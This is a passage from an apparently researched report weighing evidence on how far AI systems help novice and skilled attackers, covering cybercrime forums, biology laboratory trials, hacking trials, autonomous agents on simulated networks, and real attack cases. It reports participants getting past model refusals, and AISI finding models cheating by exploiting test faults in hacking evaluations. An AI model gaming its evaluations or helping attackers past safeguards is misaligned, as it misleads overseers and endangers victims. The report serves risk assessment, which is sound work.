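| Built at least one attack | 148 |
| Negotiated with at least one victim | 119 |
| Appear never to have received a ransom | 114 |

All 194 LockBit affiliates had access to the same service, and many had paid thousands to join, but as many as 59% of them made nothing from it. One of the others built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims after LockBit's leader claimed to have expelled him for attacking a children's hospital. These differences suggest that affiliates still needed some ability of their own, but don't prove it, because some may have joined late, been unlucky with their victims or lost interest. Those who made nothing may still have caused a great deal of damage.

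Existing services also affect how much uplift AI can provide. If a novice can already download a working script, an AI system that writes another adds little. Hughes and colleagues found roughly this in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Low-skilled users had little use for AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Most of those who did find AI useful for coding were already skilled, and they used it for ordinary software development, such as checking for errors. The novices in these forums also wanted friends and a reputation, which a chatbot is poorly suited to provide.

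Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures that correspond fairly closely to the adviser and the agent. In "vibercrime", chatbots that write code make it easier to start out as a criminal but leave the criminal economy much as it is. In a "stand-alone complex", one person buys a system that does the work of a criminal gang, automating what several specialist services now do. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of serious disruption of either kind. AI had mainly spread in areas already highly automated, such as social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

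Their data run only to the end of 2025, so they are better evidence about chatbots and early coding tools than about current agents. Forum posts may also miss people who work with an agent and so have no reason to visit a forum. An agent could replace more of a criminal service than a chatbot can, because much of what customers pay for is the labour of setting up and running the tools. An agent can also adapt to situations that nobody has written a script for. For harmful tasks that no criminal market offers as a service, people have no ready-made alternative to an agent, and the uplift could be much larger.

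### What an agent still needs from its user

Even an agent with all the necessary knowledge needs a goal, access, money, and somebody who can judge whether it has succeeded. Garicano calls part of this the "packaging cost", the cost of turning a messy need into a clear task. It includes specifying the job, providing the right data and verifying the result. If packaging costs more than the AI's work is worth, nobody will create the task.

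Specifying the goal can take more knowledge than it seems to. The shop owner knows that she wants her website moved, but she may not think to mention, as an expert would, that her orders arrive through a separate email account. A better agent can ask about this, so users should need less knowledge as agents improve, but an agent can't ask about something that neither it nor the user knows is important.

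Access covers whatever the agent can't reach from where it is running, such as accounts, private data, equipment and materials. For a physical task, it also includes someone to do the manual work. An agent may be able to obtain some of this itself, particularly in hacking, where gaining access is often the task, but it can't create a laboratory.

The user also has to pay for the agent. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an autonomous agent costs as much as it would earn working alone, so a very capable one could be expensive for someone using it for something that makes no money. If computing power became as plentiful as in Garicano's scenario, cost would no longer be much of an obstacle.

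Legitimate organisations often need a person to take responsibility as well. Garicano's example is radiology. By 2017 some AI systems could beat radiologists on certain benchmarks, yet radiologists' wages and demand for their work have reached record highs, partly because hospitals need somebody to be liable for a diagnosis. An attacker has no regulator or insurer to satisfy and can let an agent act unsupervised as soon as he thinks it will probably work. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms therefore doesn't imply slow adoption by criminals.

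The ability to judge whether an agent has succeeded is the hardest thing for its user to do without. Xu and colleagues extend Garicano's model of hierarchy to include AI errors, and their conclusion seems to contradict the idea that an agent frees its user from needing expertise. They assume that AI's mistakes look just like correct answers, that the firm has every answer checked, and that workers can check only what they understand. Under these assumptions, a firm that automates routine work should hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, while a firm that uses AI to assist its workers can hire less knowledgeable ones.

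Suppose that AI takes over the easiest 40% of problems and gets one in ten of them wrong. Checking an answer takes half as long as solving the problem, and correcting a wrong one takes 80% as long. The labour needed per problem falls from 1 to 0.83, made up of 0.6 for the problems people still solve, 0.2 for checking and 0.03 for corrections. Because the firm pays fewer people, it can afford to employ more knowledgeable ones, who will consult experts less often. With the other costs Xu and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, the ideal worker's knowledge rises from 0.65 to 0.78. It can never be lower than the AI's level, since a less knowledgeable worker couldn't check everything the AI does.

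This doesn't carry over well to attackers, so we can't rely on it to restrict the use of capable agents to people with considerable knowledge. Xu and colleagues' firm checks everything because a mistake could cost it far more than the task is worth, whereas someone who sends a million fraudulent emails can tolerate a great many bad ones. Checking is also often easier than doing the task. For example, an attacker who receives a ransom payment knows the attack worked without needing an expert.

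Users have a much harder time telling whether their work has succeeded when the result isn't visible. Most of the professionals who built a predictive model in Ma and colleagues' study didn't notice that its accuracy was meaningless. A novice in a laboratory could be in a worse position, because a failed experiment and a successful one may both produce a tube of clear liquid. He would need another test to tell them apart, the skill to run it and enough knowledge to interpret the result.

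## Evidence from biology: written tests and laboratory work

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices in biology. Both compared people who had language models from 2025 with people who had only the internet. In one study, participants answered questions and wrote programs at a computer, and AI more than tripled their accuracy. In the other, participants did practical work in a laboratory, and no more of them finished it with AI than without it.

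| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Time allowed | up to 13 hours for the longest task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Measure of success | correct answers | completing three core tasks |
| Result with internet only | about 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with AI | over 17% | 5.2% |

### Better than experts, but often worse than the AI

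Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of tasks. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, did the longer design and coding tasks, usually one each. Participants with AI could put the same question to several models and compare the answers.

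Novices with AI answered 17% of the questions correctly. That is a low score, even though the questions were deliberately hard and many asked for every correct statement in a list.

For four of the tests, the researchers also had scores from experts, who could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI averaged 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring about 33% compared with about 25% for novices with AI.

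This comparison somewhat favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30. The extra time can't be the whole explanation, since novices without AI had just as long and did far worse than the experts on the virology test. But the experts might have done better with 90 minutes.

In its summary of the study, Scale AI claims that years of studying biology can sometimes be "approximated in hours with an LLM". That may be true of people's answers, but not necessarily of their competence.

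Novices using AI also often scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, models alone scored 61% and novices with AI scored 42%. Measured against the models' scores, *b* in the levelling equation was at most about 0.5 on the first test and 0.7 on the second, even if the novices would have scored zero without AI.

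About 81% of participants asked the AI directly for answers at some point, and 83% tried to check its responses. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some novices may have replaced right answers with wrong ones when checking, because they had little knowledge to check against.

Working for longer helped people with AI more than people without it. Participants recorded their best guess every half hour, and on most tests the scores of those with AI kept improving while the others' barely changed. AI also made people more confident, and their confidence became a slightly better guide to whether they were right. But when participants with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time (compared with 35% for those without it). Such overconfidence loses a mark on a test, but in a laboratory it may lead someone to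 spend a week acting on a wrong answer.

On one of the eight sets of tasks, a long design exercise, AI made no clear difference: people with it scored 53% and people without it 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, and they suggest that it therefore tested reading rather than the ability to find knowledge. The added-knowledge model also predicts little benefit in this case, since AI can't add much for people who already have the knowledge in front of them. However, only about 15 people did the exercise, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

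Safeguards didn't seem to hinder participants much. About 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' restrictions on dangerous biology. That figure comes from error-prone automatic labelling of participants' written notes. The labels also recorded refusals by AI for 22% of people working without it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial was open only to people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some biology but had little laboratory experience.

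The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out how to do each task and operate the equipment, and choose from a stock of materials that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask another person for help. The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

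The five tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus, and three of them formed the core sequence. The researchers chose materials and tasks that were safe for beginners.

| Share of participants who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary exercise | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% |
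| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The bottom row shows the result that the researchers had committed in advance to treating as the main one. Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The uncertainty range for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

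The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. In a separate survey, experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual completion rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore strong evidence against the very large effect that the forecasters expected, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

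### Signs of a smaller effect

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference was on the first core task, where those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded at that task with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference. This suggests that AI helped with that task, but the researchers made several such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, so this result could have been significant by chance.

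The researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, there is about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis, but it draws more information from a trial in which most people failed.

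The estimate is for one task, and a real project would need several. If three tasks were independent and each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become almost three times as likely to succeed. For the three core tasks in the trial, though, the same model gives a ratio of only 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. AI seemed to help with some of these tasks and not others, and a project that depends on every task benefits little if AI doesn't help with the hardest one.

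AI also seemed to help people start tasks and get further in them. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because somebody who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. Allowing for this, the researchers put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

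None of this progress matters on a threshold task if people still don't finish. But the trial stopped after eight weeks, and an attacker might keep going. Participants who had got further by then may have been closer to succeeding, or they may have reached a step they couldn't have completed however long they had.

### Did experience change the uplift?

The trial tested whether AI's effect depended on experience, but only on the first core task, where enough people succeeded to make the test possible. It detected no such relationship. AI's estimated effect on the odds of success shrank by about a third for each additional standard deviation of biology experience, which would be a levelling effect. But the uncertainty range runs from a reduction of two-thirds to an increase of more than a third, so the gains could also have been equal or slightly larger for more experienced people.

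Participants' experience also varied very little, averaging about 5 on a scale from 0 to 30. The test compared people who had barely used a laboratory with people who had used one a little, so it can't show how much a trained biologist would have gained.

General reasoning ability mattered more than experience. Participants who did better on a puzzle test were more likely to succeed at the first core task, and this advantage was about the same with AI as without it. If AI had been doing most of the thinking, as an agent would, ability should have mattered less in the AI group. The pattern fits a chat assistant whose advice people still had to understand and carry out, although participants took the puzzle test at the end of the trial and some did not take it.

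People who used AI more weren't clearly more successful at that task. Use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's text). Extra use may still have helped, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. Over the trial, participants with AI became less confident in how much it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

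### Clumsy hands or wrong plans?

Many people took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the barrier. On this reading, novices got adequate instructions from the models but lacked the practical skill to follow them. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. These explanations lead to very different expectations about newer models, since better advice would do little for people who lacked practical skill.

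The trial's original figures seemed to support the first explanation. On the second core task, participants had to plan the work at a computer before doing it at the bench. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. It looked as if 44 people had planned correctly and then failed at the bench.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, draws on the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It found that many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, including the right materials, and then used the wrong ones. Judging by their last attempts, far fewer had a plan that could have worked.

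| Second core task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed this task, 17 never requested materials, 31 followed a plan that couldn't have succeeded however skilfully they carried it out, and 17 had a workable plan but failed anyway. Nearly half of the failures therefore came from bad plans, and only about a quarter clearly came from the practical work.

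Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%. If the 31 people with bad plans had all had good ones and succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more would have finished. That would have brought the total to 25 out of 77, or roughly a third, compared with 18% in the internet group. Better plans alone could then have turned a null result on this task into a sizeable uplift.

That is probably too optimistic, because people who found a workable plan may have been more careful or more able than those who didn't. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41% as an upper bound on the practical success rate. The figures also give some support to the tacit-knowledge reading, since more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed in the laboratory.

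Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts that models often gave incorrect advice, and the original paper also noted frequent errors in this part of the work. Participants could also have produced bad plans by misreading a correct answer or leaving out something the model needed to know. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to get the materials right. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

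This helps reconcile the two February studies. The novices answering written questions were much more accurate with AI than without it, but still usually wrong. Someone who needs to make several correct choices in a row can get much better at each one and still rarely get them all right. AI could therefore produce a large gain on written questions and almost none in completed laboratory work, even if handling the equipment added no difficulty.

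### What newer models might change

If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, the result may soon be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that the older models performed much worse with poorly written prompts. They conclude that trials with newer models could show more uplift.

The finding about prompts may matter as much as the one about mistakes. An AI that needs a precise, technical question to give a good answer helps people who already know enough to ask one, as in the multiplier model. The user's knowledge matters less if the AI can interpret vague questions, so an AI that gained this ability would raise *b* even if its knowledge stayed the same.

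Other evidence suggests that models have become better at this kind of planning. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols. By the spring of 2026, the newest models were scoring 55% to 61% on the virology troubleshooting test on their own, about as well as teams of leading virologists. The novices who scored 28% on that test had used older models, so the gap comes partly from better models and partly from what is lost when a novice uses the model.

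But the 2026 comparison covers only the models' advice, so it doesn't show whether novices would have followed the better advice or managed the practical work afterwards. It checked whether new models repeat old mistakes, which can't rule out new ones. The detailed count of failures also comes from one task with an unusually large planning component. Better advice might make less difference on a task that depends more on dexterity or on judging by eye.

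SecureBio, which designed the virology test and took part in the computer study, works to reduce biological risks, so it has reasons to be concerned about uplift. That doesn't undermine the count of unworkable plans, because anyone with the notebooks could repeat it, but it is a reason to want an independent test of what newer models change.

Such a test takes a long time. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. METR (2026), which helped set up the trial, thinks somebody should have run one earlier. It blames a shortage of talented people, especially those who can organise a complicated trial, more than a shortage of money.

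### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

A smaller study shows in more detail where practical help succeeds and fails. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet.

On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days. Nearly all the difference arose on the second day, which three of the five people with AI completed, compared with one of the four people without AI who reached it. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt. The paper reports final totals of four out of five with AI and three out of five without, but its own counts add up to only two without AI.

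With groups this small, the result could easily be luck. If AI had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour on the first attempt would still have appeared about a quarter of the time. The staff also helped participants who got stuck, so it is harder to tell what they could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard the result as consistent with uplift but not as evidence of its size.

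Their observations are more informative. In early tests, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, because the researchers expected untrained people to prefer pictures and sound to text. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

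The red button is a small example of knowledge that doesn't fit neatly into either side of the dispute. The volunteers needed to know how the particular machine in front of them worked, which was neither a manual skill nor something in a general textbook. A model could supply that knowledge from the right manual or a clear photograph, but only if the user thought to provide one. In Active Site's trial, 40% of people with AI never uploaded a picture.

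Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such studies will ever be large enough for conventional statistical tests. They recommend recording in detail how people succeed or fail, and dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Active Site's trial partly departed from the second recommendation, since participants had to pass the first core task before they could try the third. This was realistic, but it left fewer people to test on the later work. The reanalysis of the notebooks supports the first recommendation, because it showed how many people had started with a plan that was bound to fail, which the final success rates alone could not have shown.

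### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take a few days to learn and skills that take half a career. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that treating them as one thing makes the barrier seem more solid than it is. They arrange the skills by how long they take to acquire:

| Skill | Time to acquire |
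|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | years |

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio accept that the last of these is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter an international biological engineering competition each year. They also argue that written guidance is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

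The numbers show that these skills are common, but not that people can easily learn them alone. Students have teachers, working equipment and classmates who have just made the same mistake. The times in the table are based largely on the experience of Jia and colleagues, who had about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. People who have practised a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn.

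Active Site's trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher, and its results support part of the argument. More than half of the internet group managed the first core task, which people usually learn from a mentor. They took a median of about 45 days, compared with about 31 for the AI group, and both groups were working on other tasks at the same time. This fits the claim that novices can learn the basics in weeks. But fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at the second or third core task, and hardly anyone completed all three.

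Sceptics stress the practical judgement that laboratory work requires. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous pathogen is much harder than a written recipe suggests. When a delicate experiment fails, the experimenter has to work out why and what to change next time, which takes more than a textbook. Jia and colleagues would agree that such judgement is hard to acquire, but they disagree with the sceptics about how often a person needs it to cause harm. Neither side can settle that question in public without describing the routes to harm it has in mind.

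Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, has a different reason for caution. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path, with technical, practical and motivational barriers throughout. She also thinks it is very hard to test the risk of the whole path, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. Active Site's participants, for example, had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials from the first day, both of which a person acting alone would have to find.

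If Jia and colleagues are right that the barrier is low, and novices can learn the basic skills in a few weeks from videos and practice, they can do so without AI. That would imply that the risk was already higher than people thought before chatbots existed, and that AI adds little to this part of it. AI could add more to diagnosing failures, at the top of the list, because the virology test measures that skill and models now do well on it. AI may therefore be able to supply the tacit knowledge that takes people longest to acquire more easily than the skills they can learn in a few weeks.

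But a good score on a written test is only indirect evidence of that. The questions describe what happened, whereas a novice in the lab has to notice it first. If the only visible sign of a problem is a slight change in colour, a model can't diagnose it until the user mentions the colour or sends a photograph that shows it.

### People who already have some training

These studies show very little about how much AI helps people who have laboratory training, because the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study worked without AI and the other two studies recruited only beginners. The studies therefore leave open whether AI in biology multiplies expertise or levels it.

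*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* contrasts its results with recent demonstrations in which trained researchers worked successfully with AI systems. It suggests that experts ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, much as in the studies of programmers and data scientists. But these demonstrations, like Anthropic's coding transcripts, show that experts do well with AI without showing how much they gained from it.

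The count of failures on the second core task suggests one way training could matter. Suppose that AI raises the chance of having a workable plan from 50% to 90%. For a novice who succeeds with a workable plan 41% of the time, the overall chance of success rises from about 21% to 37%. For a technician from another field, who knows as little about planning this task but succeeds with a workable plan 90% of the time, it rises from 45% to 81%. AI multiplies both chances by 1.8, but the technician gains 36 percentage points and the novice 16.

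All these numbers except the 41% are invented, but the pattern is general. When a job requires both a good plan and practical skill, the person with more practical skill gains more from a better plan. An experienced specialist in the same field might gain less than either of them, because she would already have had a workable plan.

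## Evidence from hacking: assisted people and autonomous agents

Hacking takes place inside computers, so an AI agent can carry out an attack as well as plan it, and the user doesn't need hands-on skill. In a RAND trial that ended in January 2026, people who could consult a chatbot did not do clearly better on a set of hacking challenges than people who couldn't. Within months, RAND gave the same challenges to an agent, and it solved all of them.

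### People with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. The 157 participants included novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use models from 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

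Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which are series of steps against a practice system where each step makes the next possible. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Nearly everybody failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those results can't show who gained more.

On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants gained 5. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence of levelling. But a trial of this size can't reliably detect a 13-point difference. The technical participants may also have had less room to improve, if more of them could finish the chain without AI.

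Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, which could hide part of the benefit. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed.

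Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. Help with only the first steps improves the chance of completing a long attack much less than help with every step. If a novice has a 50% chance of completing each step in a five-step chain, the chance of finishing is 3%. Raising the first step to 80% raises the chance of finishing to only 5%, while raising all five to 80% raises it to 33%.

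Safeguards also hindered participants in RAND's trial. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer them at some point, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured what a non-expert could get from ordinary commercial models in 2025, which may be less than those models could have given without safeguards. Active Site's laboratory trial removed this obstacle by giving participants unfiltered models.

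### The same challenges with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the computing cost less than US$20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and humans intervened only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

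They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do things that both novices and fairly technical people had failed to do a few months earlier. A script kiddie no longer needs somebody else's attack program, because an agent can write one on demand and run it.

The agent equation predicts this abrupt change when an agent's skill passes the level a task needs. In the trial, by contrast, the chatbots could affect the results only through the participants.

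But the two studies differed in both the models and the way people used them, so they can't show which change mattered more. The models had certainly improved. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have more than doubled in the roughly six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

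To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a 2025 model as an agent and a 2026 model as a chatbot. If better models account for most of the change, a novice with only a chatbot should now do much better too. If most of it comes from letting the AI do the work, the trial underestimated what people could already do in 2025, because Claude Code existed then and at least one group of spies was using it.

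The second study also had no novices. The researchers know what an attack looks like when it is going well and can tell a frozen program from a slow one. A beginner might stop the agent too early or accept its report of success without checking. The study didn't give the agent to experts either, so it can't show whether they would have got more out of it.

One model also used progress that a different model had left behind on the target system, which saved time and money. This is worrying for organisations that only partly clean up after an attack, but it also means that at least one run had a head start.

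Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. Almost no one had finished the harder chains in eight hours, so the baseline was close to zero, and nearly every beginner who could get the agent to finish one would count as uplift. The number of beginners who could do this is unknown.

The more serious doubt is whether either result applies to real targets. The practice systems had known weaknesses and nobody watching them, whereas a real network may have staff who notice intruders and shut them out. The people and the agent faced the same passive targets, so comparing them is fair in that respect, but both probably did better than they would have against a defended network. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including active defenders in future tests and note that defenders may also be gaining from AI.

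### Do weaker hackers gain more?

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, reports another trial, in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try. Experts had checked that each task was possible and divided it into steps. Novices with code from mid-2025 language models got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet. The uncertainty range is 0.16 to 1.71, so the gain could be anywhere from slight to nearly two steps.

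The group with AI code got further on seven of the eight tasks. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. A second analysis, which compared tasks rather than individual attempts, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with AI code would outdo one without it, with a range of 46% to 72%. A 50% chance would mean no difference. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were too few to give a clear answer.

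Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. This looks like levelling with *b* at about a half, although it measures the distance to the best participants rather than to the AI. As in the trial with BCG consultants, part of the narrowing may have been chance if the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI. Everyone was a novice, so the finding applies only to differences among beginners and not to the gap between beginners and experts.

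Che and colleagues also tested ten models and found that they rarely refused to help with individual steps, even though the same models identified the danger in a separate evaluation. Participants in RAND's trial met refusals much more often. The requests differed, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. They suggest that how much safeguards hinder an attacker depends a good deal on what the attacker asks for.

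A hacking contest included stronger competitors. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Teams weren't assigned AI at random, so this wasn't a trial. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the human teams. AI teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges overall, but only 1.69 times as many among the top 5%. The best human team beat the best AI team.

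These ratios suggest levelling, but top teams may still have gained more solved challenges than average ones. If an average human team solved 5 challenges and a top team 20, multiplying by those ratios would take them to 16 and about 34, gains of 11 and about 14. Teams that choose to enter with AI agents may also be better than those that don't, and the top 5% of AI teams would be only six teams. The AI teams' advantage was largest on challenges of medium difficulty, which are the least likely to be solved by nearly every team or by almost none.

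### Attacks on whole networks

Single challenges are easier than breaking into an organisation, which involves finding a way in, moving from one machine to another and recovering from mistakes. AISI builds simulated company networks to test whether an AI agent can do all this alone. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

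Spending more on computing improves results on this kind of test. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical sophistication to do this. An attacker with an agent can therefore get some results by paying for more computing that would otherwise require skill.

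The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with a planted route through it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected network with no planted route. An older OpenAI model never succeeded.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
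| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes in a row don't prove perfect reliability, since an agent that failed one run in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. But the change from one model to the next is much too large to be luck.

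The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier simulations. It affects who gains from AI, because improvising when the standard approach fails used to distinguish an expert from a script kiddie, and a model that can improvise supplies more than a list of known methods.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection software but no security team to respond to alarms. A setup error also gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. A real attacker would first have to gain that access, and would usually face a more varied network with cloud services and real users.

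In other ways, the result may understate what attackers could do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling it "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve it. AISI didn't measure the effect of a person steering, so the test gives the agent's own skill, *a*, but not what an expert could add. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

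Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This may not contradict AISI's evaluation, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the unintended access may have made AISI's network easier than Irregular's toughest targets. Irregular also found almost no progress in avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on those challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although the newer model did better at attacking networks and finding flaws. If this holds more widely, agents have improved least at avoiding detection, which is the skill a watchful defender would test most.

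Researchers also have to check how a model reached its goal. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that exploits a fault in the test can get full marks without showing the skill the test is supposed to measure.

### Attackers with more and less skill

Unlike these tests, real cases involve people who want to cause harm and victims who can respond. The cases have no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI. The table lists six cases, ordered roughly from the most skilled attackers to the least.

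| Attackers | What the people contributed | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | built the system, set its direction and ordered the final theft of data | about 30 targets, a small number breached |
| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | designed automated workflows and refined them | more than 20 organisations targeted, mail stolen from at least eight |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, 2026 | got into a software company, then left nearly all the work to agents | data taken from about 200 of its customers |
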